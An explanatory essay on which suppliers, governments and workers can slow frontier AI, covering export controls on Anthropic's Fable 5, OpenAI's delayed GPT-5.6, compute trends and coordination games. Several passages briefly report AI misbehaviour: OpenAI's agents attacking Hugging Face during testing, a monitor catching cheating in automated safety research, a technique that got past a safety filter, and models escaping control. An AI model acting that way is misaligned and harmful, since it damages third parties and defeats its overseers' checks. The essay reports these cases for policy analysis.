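Commerce issued the order through an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order could cover foreigners inside the United States because export law treats giving them controlled technology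 as an export to their home country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that export law covers foreigners' use of Fable 5. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, yet it covered foreigners of every nationality. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees the answer but not the model's code or weights (the numbers it learned in training). Commerce has previously said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department could reply that a foreign company can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, a process called distillation. But the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the original code.

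Rozenshtein finds the government's position at least plausible, because answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology. He also points out that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them to it.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The order's uncertain legal basis made little difference over such a short period, since Anthropic obeyed within hours. It would matter much more in a halt meant to last a year, because courts would have time to rule.

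On 26 June, Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. DW reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, listed three conditions in his letter: Anthropic had to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could bring the restrictions back.

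### How OpenAI came to delay GPT-5.6

The Trump administration slowed OpenAI's next model without ordering the company to do so. In an executive order on 2 June, the president had told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before releasing them. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences for developing or distributing AI models.

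Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and Tom's Hardware reports, citing unnamed sources, that Lutnick phoned Sam Altman to warn him against going ahead without approval. OpenAI agreed to the limits, and on 26 June it opened the model to a small group of customers the government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The restriction covered all three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, which differ in capability and price. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent, arguing that it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend against cyberattacks.

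CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). But a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted".

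The official may have been right about the law. But two weeks before OpenAI agreed to the delay, the Commerce Department had forced the best models of OpenAI's main rival off the market in an afternoon. After that, OpenAI would have been foolish to test whether the request was really voluntary. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was creating "a backdoor licensing regime". Critics add that the regime has no published criteria and no appeal process.

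Informal power of this kind is quick, leaves little to challenge in court, and is easy to use selectively. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with hacking abilities like Fable 5's. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The company had an interest in making the order sound extreme, but its reasoning is sound, because every developer's safeguards have small gaps that officials could cite. The US government could probably stop the release of all new American frontier models for a few weeks.

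### Why stopping a release doesn't stop training

Neither intervention stopped any training. Anthropic kept its data centers and could go on building Fable 5's successor, and OpenAI could also keep building its next model while its customers waited for clearance.

A release ban affects training mainly by reducing revenue. Nineteen days without sales would cost Anthropic about $3.5 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue. The June suspension presumably cost it much less, because its older models stayed on sale. Even a ban on everything it sells would take a long time to exhaust the roughly $250 billion it now has. In the short run, a ban could speed up training, because chips that would have served customers could be used for training instead.

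A release ban also comes too late for some of the dangers that worry people most. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test, before any customer had used them. A developer can also use an unreleased model to help build the next one. A release ban directly addresses misuse by criminals, but to keep a model from escaping its makers' control, somebody has to be able to stop the work earlier.

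The June order's ban on foreign employees came closest to stopping frontier AI. For two weeks, it kept some of Anthropic's researchers from lawfully using the company's best models. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits model weights better than ordinary use, since the weights are the technology itself. A control on weights would not affect most customers, but it would bar any employee who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident from access to them. Over several years, that could slow every American developer, because many top researchers come from abroad. It would be a crude way to slow development, though, because it would also exclude foreigners who work on safety, and Americans could continue the training without them.

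The Commerce Department has no obvious way to use export law against a training run that American staff carry out on American soil. Congress could create a power to stop one. Only days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a narrower power that, like the order, concerned deployment. He wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

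### When the Pentagon punished a restriction

Earlier in 2026, the same administration had used its power over Anthropic for the opposite purpose. The Pentagon had been using Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it wanted those limits removed. Officials warned Anthropic that they might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without them, or else declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would forbid the military to buy from it.

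Amodei refused to give way. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They also banned all defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

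The ban on contractors could have done Anthropic far more damage than losing the Pentagon's business. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the Pentagon and also supply Anthropic with computing power. Taken literally, the ban would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. If both had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have lost much of the compute it needs to train models. The government would then have used a single order to turn separate suppliers into a group that could block one developer.

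The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation and blocked the ban on contractors and the ban on federal use. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and that case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

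Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing national-security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

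Losing the Pentagon as a customer did not stop Anthropic. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it kept its limits and then raised a record sum from investors.

The ruling could still discourage other companies from refusing on principle. The majority took seriously what Katsas called the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. On that reasoning, a developer's safety restriction can be a security risk. A cloud provider that wanted to cut off a reckless developer would have to consider whether the Pentagon relied on that developer's models and how it might respond.

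### Conditions attached to approval

State officials achieved more by setting conditions than the Pentagon did through punishment. OpenAI began as a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. Either could have gone to court to oppose OpenAI's restructuring into a more conventional business, and part of SoftBank's investment depended on that restructuring.

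OpenAI first planned to free the business from its nonprofit's control, but dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. That October, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said she would not object to a revised plan and set out its terms. The nonprofit appoints the new company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also won safety concessions and a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state.

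Few outsiders have obtained as much from a frontier developer as the attorneys general did. But they left the power to halt a release with a committee of OpenAI's own board, so the value of that power depends on who sits on the committee. The attorneys general can enforce the terms in court, but they gave up their strongest leverage when they let the restructuring proceed. They had that leverage only because OpenAI, unlike Google and Meta, began as a charity and needed their approval to restructure.

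A state can also act after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Because the attack happened during testing, a victory for California might affect how OpenAI develops models as well as how it sells them. But the state would first have to prove its case, which could take years, and OpenAI had already tightened its security before the lawsuit.

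The federal government has meanwhile sought promises from several developers at once. In the White House accord, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

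The accord covers the leading American developers, so none of them falls behind the others by complying. This addresses part of Anthropic's stated reason for not promising to act alone. An outside auditor may find that a training run is unsafe, but that finding doesn't give the auditor authority to stop it. The companies do have some reason to keep promises that no law enforces, because they have seen what the Commerce Department can do by sending a letter.

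### When one government refuses and another permits

Developers increasingly depend on governments abroad as well. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW data center in Abu Dhabi on a campus planned to reach 5 GW. The Emirati authorities could withhold land, gas or permits while the site is unfinished. Once it is running, they could cut its power or seize the chips. Abu Dhabi's state-backed investors have also invested in American developers and could decline to provide more money.

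Closing the one-gigawatt site in the Emirates would not stop OpenAI. One gigawatt is less than 3% of the 38 GW of capacity that SemiAnalysis expects to open in the United States in 2027. The Emirates also need American licences to import the chips, so the US government could respond by blocking the next shipment. A Gulf government has more to gain from bargaining over terms, such as a share of the computing power for its own companies, than from closing the site.

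When a small host refuses new data centers, developers usually build them nearby. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to early 2022 because they used so much electricity and land. The pause protected Singapore's grid, but developers went across the strait to Johor, in Malaysia, which became one of the largest data center markets in Southeast Asia.

The United States would be much harder to replace. If Congress banned frontier training, American developers could not take their data centers abroad, and they would struggle to find enough spare capacity elsewhere. The Commerce Department could also stop them from sending their models' weights to foreign sites. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the Trump administration rescinded a general control on weights in May 2025, but the department could bring one back.

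Such a ban would stop most frontier work, at least until Chinese developers, whose supply chain is partly separate, caught up. They are some months behind now, but catching up might take longer than that. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have improved their models by distilling American ones, and a ban would leave them no newer American models to distill. If they did catch up, the United States would have to decide whether to keep its ban while another country took the lead.

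American and Chinese organisations released 89% of the frontier models that Akimitsu counted for 2025, so their two governments together could come close to blocking all frontier development, which no pair of companies or towns could do. If either government permitted the work, the other could only delay it, and each would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

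## Will developers need these actors less over time?

A developer that wants to stay at the frontier is becoming more dependent on others, because it needs more chips, money and electricity every year. Matching today's best models takes less of each every year, so a developer that only wants to do that is becoming less dependent.

Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Chips had become cheaper and algorithms had improved, so more people could afford a given level of performance. The paper calls this the access effect. But the same improvements let the biggest spenders train better models for their money, so they still tend to reach new capabilities first.

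The people who supply frontier developers keep their power if only the most advanced models are dangerous. But if models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, more people can build a dangerous model each year, and with less help.

### Staying at the frontier takes more every year

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, it grows 125-fold in three years. Better chips absorb only part of the growth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and that hardware spending has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade.

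GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in rented compute to train, an amount a start-up could raise in a single funding round. Anthropic's commitments to buy compute now total roughly $800 billion. A developer spending on this scale needs money from the stock market, long-term supply contracts for memory chips, and towns that will accept gigawatt data centers. It also has fewer suppliers to choose from, because few can fill such large orders.

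Better methods have not replaced compute at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated how much of each model's score on a broad exam came from training compute, from techniques shared across the field, and from the developer's own methods. For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90% of the performance. The compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared techniques made each unit of compute only 7.5 times as effective.

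Most of those models came out before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning to teach reasoning. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Frontier developers may therefore depend on compute somewhat less than the evidence from those older models suggests, but they still buy as much as they can get.

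### Reaching a fixed capability takes less

Suppose a capability needs all the compute in a one-gigawatt data center today, and the compute it needs falls threefold a year. After three years, a 37 MW data center would be enough. New York's moratorium covers only data centers above 50 MW, so it would not apply. After two more years, a 4 MW site would be enough, and satellite imagery may not reveal sites below about 10 MW.

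The cost falls even faster because compute also gets cheaper. If compute per dollar also grows 1.5-fold each year, a $1 billion training run would cost about $11 million after three years. A developer could raise that from one rich person, so investors would have almost no chance of blocking the run.

The number of developers that have enough compute for the run depends on how compute is spread among them. Suppose five organisations have at least 1,000 units each, and 27 times as many have at least a twenty-seventh of that amount. Then 135 organisations could build the model after three years. If each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refused would fall from 59% with five organisations to less than one in a million with 135. The table applies the same rule to other rates of progress.

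| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Units needed after three years | Organisations with enough compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 125 | 40 |
| 3-fold | 37 | 135 |
| 6-fold | 5 | about 1,100 |
| 10-fold | 1 | 5,000 |

Chip makers would keep more of their power than investors or towns, since most of the 135 would use chips made by TSMC. But each developer would need so few chips that it could probably manage with those already on the market.

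Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that, for language models, it halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.7-fold fall each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a yearly rate of two- to sixfold. Epoch AI guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between two and fifty. It says the evidence is poor, because few developers publish their training compute and some tune their models to do well on benchmarks. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its higher figure from the models that used the least compute to match a level an earlier model had already reached. Their developers could copy techniques or train on the leaders' outputs, so the sixtyfold rate measures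 how fast developers catch up rather than how fast they discover something new.

The savings might also shrink if developers could not get more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data.

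*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this idea. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute. Capability equals *A* × *T* until *A* reaches *T*, and then stays at *T*². With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further has no effect. If real progress works even partly like this, a halt to new chips would eventually slow algorithmic progress at the frontier too.

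Withholding cooperation would do less to stop smaller developers from catching up. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to reach one modest exam score fell 50-fold in about two years.

### When anyone can download the model

People who want a capability may not need to train a model, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to run or modify. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model, according to *The Closing Window*. The weights of the top open-weight models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no supplier can take them back once people have copied them.

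The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On a different index, Epoch AI put the average lag in early 2026 at four months.

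The lag looks longer in tests that matter more for safety. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures the gap in hacking ability. In April, the US government's testers at CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, but only four to six months on public ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to questions they have seen. The 93-day figure therefore probably understates the lag.

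Refusing to help a frontier developer does the most good before a dangerous capability first appears. If suppliers stop the first model that has it, others have nothing to copy. If they wait until after its release, they can still slow the next model, but an open-weight model that matches the current one may be available within a year. That would require developers to keep publishing their weights, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases.

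### Ways round particular suppliers

A frontier developer can also try to do its suppliers' jobs itself, which is the way to escape their caution in Heninger's thought experiment. Most of these efforts make the developer less dependent on one group but still dependent on another.

| Route | Does it exist at scale? | Who loses power | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing chips | Yes | Nvidia | TSMC, ASML, memory makers |
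| Merging with a richer company | Yes | Outside investors | Chip makers, regulators |
| Training across several sites | Yes, between a company's own data centers | Any one town or utility | Chip makers, national governments |
| Building abroad | Partly | American towns and states | US export officials, host governments |
| Data centers in orbit | No, only small experiments and plans | Towns, utilities | Chip makers, launch companies, regulators |

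**Chips.** Google has used AI chips it designed itself since 2015 and trains its Gemini models on them. OpenAI agreed with Broadcom in October 2025 to install 10 GW of custom chips by the end of 2029. Google and OpenAI still need another company to manufacture their designs. A developer that built its own fab could stop relying on TSMC, but it would have to buy lithography machines from ASML.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, giving it the backing of a large rocket and satellite business. xAI therefore no longer has to persuade investors to fund AI research by itself. But neither company makes frontier AI chips, and xAI's turbines in Mississippi still led to a court case.

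Chips constantly exchange updates during training, so developers prefer to keep them close together. But Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers in 2023, and in 2025 Microsoft linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to work on the same training runs. Splitting a run lets a developer use smaller sites that are easier to power. More towns then have to agree, but the developer depends less on any one of them. If a run needs any ten of fifty possible sites, each in a different town, at least 41 towns would have to refuse in order to block it.

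Training over ordinary internet connections is much less advanced. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model this way across three continents, but it was far smaller than frontier models. If the method improved enough, a developer could hide a large run by splitting it among many small clusters. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory in unsupervised clusters or asking internet providers to look for signs of such training in their traffic.

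American developers have announced large projects in the Gulf, Europe and Asia, including Stargate UAE. These projects make it easier for a developer to leave a hostile state or county, but the US government can still refuse to license the export of the chips. Most of the largest sites are still in the United States.

**Orbit.** In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centers. Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027, and the start-up Starcloud put one H100 into orbit in November 2025. Satellites get plenty of sunlight, but they can only lose heat by radiating it. A flat panel at 27°C radiates about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides, so a gigawatt data center would need more than a square kilometre of radiators.

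An orbital data center would not need a zoning permit or a local utility, but it would need rockets, and SpaceX launches far more than anyone else. A rival developer that moved to orbit could end up depending on a dominant launch company that owns one of its competitors, whereas on the ground it could choose among thousands of towns.

### Replacing the engineers

Developers may find it easier to replace researchers than chip makers. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's internal code, but much of that code may be routine, so the figure may overstate how far Claude has replaced researchers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses a measure based on difficulty, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code. That share rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to mid-2026, which is a large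 increase but doesn't show that the engineers have become unnecessary.

AI systems can now also carry out whole research projects if someone defines the goal. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026) describes how Claude tried to fix ten faults in small models, including deception and flattery. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it, tested the result and tried again. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while six experienced researchers closed 20%. However, each of the 28 people who took part across the ten faults had at most eight hours and could not revise a method after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run on deception. Anthropic found that starting from the humans' ideas did not improve Claude's results.

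A second experiment came closer to the work that staff at frontier developers do. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its safety training. Within 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended research tasks. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments each model specified. Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, at about a thirtieth of the cost, though the efficiency estimate is highly uncertain (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models' compute efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but improvement in their final scores has not accelerated in the same way.

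In both studies, people chose the problem and decided what counted as success. Neither study tested whether models could make those choices well. That ability is hard to measure because experts often disagree. Anthropic built a test from safety researchers' choices within 92 pairs of research proposals, and estimates that other researchers would agree with those choices only about 77% of the time. People also have to watch for cheating, since a monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts of the automated safety research. Many AI researchers working together would still have to divide up their work and combine the results, which may limit how much they can speed up the work.

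Automation weakens a walkout by reducing the number of people each team needs. In the earlier example, each team had eight people and could keep going with three, so six departures from one team were enough to stall a training run. If AI lets each team manage with one person, all eight members of a team have to leave to stall the run, and if the teams need nobody, a walkout can't stall it.

Companies may also cut staff as they automate, which would give each remaining employee more leverage for a while. If a team shrinks to two people and needs both, either can stop the training run. But employees who expect to lose all their leverage eventually have a reason to agree now, while their employers still need them, on what would make them refuse to cooperate.

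### China's separate supply chain

China could continue frontier development without the consent of American investors, towns or engineers. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, trains a large share of the world's AI researchers and has its own chip designers and fabs. Its weak point is chips, because export controls keep it from buying the best ones and the machines that make them.

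Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. The two Chinese companies kept up partly by learning from the leading developers. Epoch AI thinks training on a stronger model's outputs can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Anthropic's model Claude, and about 4 billion tokens from another model have been enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability.

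Copying shortens the time a developer needs to catch up. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about two years to match today's frontier if efficiency improved threefold a year. At MIRI's sixtyfold rate for catching up, it would need less than seven months, which is close to the lag testers observe. The lag can also shrink suddenly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic's chief executive put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks, though not all of these tested hacking.

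Refusals in the West would therefore slow the whole field, even after China caught up and took the lead. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers could probably match the last published American models within a year. To go further, they would have to make their own discoveries, with far fewer chips and nobody ahead to copy.

Most of that delay depends on China remaining short of chips. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run, as Chinese factories improve. If they catch up, TSMC and ASML will no longer be able to slow Chinese developers by refusing to sell. China's own chipmakers could still refuse in principle, but would be very unlikely to unless Beijing told them to.

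## Why are these powers so rarely used for safety?

Chip makers, lenders, towns and engineers can all slow some frontier AI work, but few have done so because they feared what a model might do. No chip maker, cloud provider, lender or utility appears to have turned away a frontier developer on safety grounds. The clearest cases of restraint for safety came from a developer and from governments. OpenAI twice paused some of its own training, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5, and two state attorneys general got OpenAI to accept safety terms.

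### Six explanations

There are at least six plausible reasons for this, and each predicts something different about who would refuse and when.

| Why they don't refuse | What we should see if this is the main reason |
|---|---|
| They profit from AI | Those who gain least refuse most, and refusals become more common when they are cheap |
| They think the risk is low, or the benefits greater | Those who are most worried refuse most |
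| They expect someone to replace them | Sole suppliers refuse more often than suppliers with many competitors |
| Their legal duties concern other matters | Those who may refuse for any reason, or whose duties include safety, refuse for safety |
| They can't tell which models are dangerous | Refusals follow visible accidents, or come from people with inside knowledge |
| They can trade their consent for something else | Refusals end when someone offers money or local benefits |

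Money is a large part of the reason. People who live near a proposed data center earn little from AI, and their local governments have refused more often than anyone else. The chip makers, who earn the most, have not refused at all. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said publicly that they agreed AI development should slow down. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of their largest chip supplier, Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*).

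But suppliers have also passed up chances to promote safety that would have cost them very little. SK hynix, for instance, doesn't appear to have used the memory shortage to favour developers that accept outside testing. It may not have wanted to offend customers it will need when the shortage ends, or it may never have considered the idea.

Many suppliers probably think the risk is low, but that isn't the main reason, because most people who think it is high don't refuse either. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly shared Jacob Coxon's fears but stayed at Anthropic. Their chief executive, Dario Amodei, also takes the danger seriously, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can build it safely.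 He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that careful developers could do so.

Nearly 500 local governments have paused or banned data centers, even though developers have thousands of other towns to choose from. ASML and TSMC have kept selling to Western developers, though they have no close substitutes and so ought to worry least about being replaced. The towns act despite being replaceable because they want quiet and cheap electricity, which they get even if the data center goes to the next county. A ban would not help a town that wanted to prevent a dangerous model, because the developer could build elsewhere. The fear of being replaced therefore discourages only people whose aim requires that nobody else step in, such as the safety researchers Benton describes, who fear that less careful people would take their jobs.

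Legal duties explain much of what public bodies do. Utilities have a duty to serve, and zoning boards have to base their decisions on a building's local effects. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to protect OpenAI's charitable mission, which included safety, so they bargained for safety. The Commerce Department's job includes keeping dangerous technology from foreign adversaries, and it acted over a hacking risk. But venture funds, engineers and (in most cases) chip makers face no such limits, and they seldom refuse to cooperate either.

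Suppliers and investors also have little information to act on. When OpenAI paused its training, and when the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, somebody could point to a specific failure. A utility knows only how much electricity a building draws, and an investor relies on a prospectus. But the attack on Hugging Face was public by late July, and no supplier appears to have cut OpenAI off or set new terms because of it.

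The last explanation, trading, fits a surprising number of cases. Saline Township gave up its refusal in a legal settlement. SoftBank used its staged payments to obtain a restructuring that would make OpenAI a better investment. President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue, even though Washington had justified the control on security grounds.

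A hypothetical example shows why such trades are hard to resist. Suppose a town of 10,000 people can block a data center, and the developer would pay $100 million, or $10,000 per resident, to prevent that. Suppose also that blocking it would lower everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a million, which is probably an overestimate for a single site. That reduction is worth $10 to a resident who values their own life at $10 million, a little less than US regulators do, so the town takes the money. The same reduction is worth $3.4 billion to the 340 million people in the United States, or 34 times what the developer paid, but the developer has to bargain only with the town.

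A chip maker or investor who refused would also bear the cost alone, while everyone shared the benefit. This is probably the main reason private suppliers don't refuse, and it applies even to those who believe the risk is serious. An investor who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster faces that 10% whether or not they buy Anthropic's shares. For public bodies, the limits of their legal duties matter more. It is harder to tell how much low estimates of the risk contribute, because people who earn their living from AI also have a motive to believe it is safe.

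### Gene Sharp's theory of power

The dependence argument resembles an older theory about dictators. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp argued that rulers have no power of their own. They need people to run offices, collect taxes, supply skills and materials, and punish those who disobey. If enough of those people stop cooperating and persist despite punishment, the ruler can no longer rule.

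Sharp had studied Norway's teachers, who did this under German occupation. In 1942 Vidkun Quisling's collaborationist government ordered them to join a new fascist union. Most of the country's roughly 12,000 teachers refused in writing. The police arrested about 1,000 and sent several hundred to the Arctic, but Quisling had no other teachers to put in the schools. By the end of the year he had released the prisoners and stopped trying to make teachers join.

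Sharp knew that people rarely withdraw their cooperation, and he listed reasons why they obey, including habit, fear of punishment, a sense of duty, self-interest, indifference and a lack of confidence that they could do anything else. Several of these reasons apply to AI's suppliers. For example, an electrician who wires a data center is probably indifferent to the company that will train models there.

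The peace researcher Brian Martin, in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), objected that this picture of rulers and subjects is too simple because it treats obedience as an individual choice and leaves out the structures that shape that choice, such as markets, bureaucracies and the subordination of women. Under capitalism there is often no single ruler to disobey. A worker whose pension fund owns Nvidia shares helps pay for AI without deciding to, and gains when it grows. Martin still thought the theory was valuable to activists, because it directs them to the people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

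In some ways, Sharp's theory fits companies better than it fits citizens. A supplier that refuses a developer's order doesn't risk prison, because the developer has no police. Refusal also doesn't require thousands of participants, because one company can be a blocking set.

It fits worse in other ways that seem more important. Quisling had to threaten the teachers, whereas developers pay their suppliers well. Sharp expected violent repression to backfire by turning bystanders against the ruler, but a generous contract doesn't make anyone angry. Shareholders can also replace a manager who refuses a profitable customer on grounds of conscience. And while the teachers faced one government, if suppliers cut off one developer, its competitors get the chips. Sharp's theory is therefore a good guide to who could stop frontier AI, but Martin's criticism better explains why they don't.

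### When restraint resembles a stag hunt

Developers and governments often say that holding back is pointless because others will go ahead. In March 2026 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that believing this can help make it true.

Like Grace, Carlsmith doubts that AI development has to be a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if the other does, and to chase hares if the other doesn't.

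He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If your country gets there first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If the rival does, it is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. If you expect the rival to rush, it makes sense to rush too, because winning lowers the risk and leaves you in charge if humanity survives. But if the rival is going to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and leading the world may not be worth that.

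Whether it is worth it depends on how you value the futures in which people survive. Suppose you score a future your country leads at 100, one the rival leads at 50, a shared one at 75 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Carlsmith's probabilities then give these average scores:

| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 35 | 50 |
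| You hold back | 20 | 67.5 |

With these scores, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 46% chance that its rival will too. Two governments with the same fears and interests could therefore race if each saw a 40% chance of the other holding back, and hold back if each saw a 50% chance. When a government announces that its rival is bound to race, it lowers both governments' estimates of that chance.

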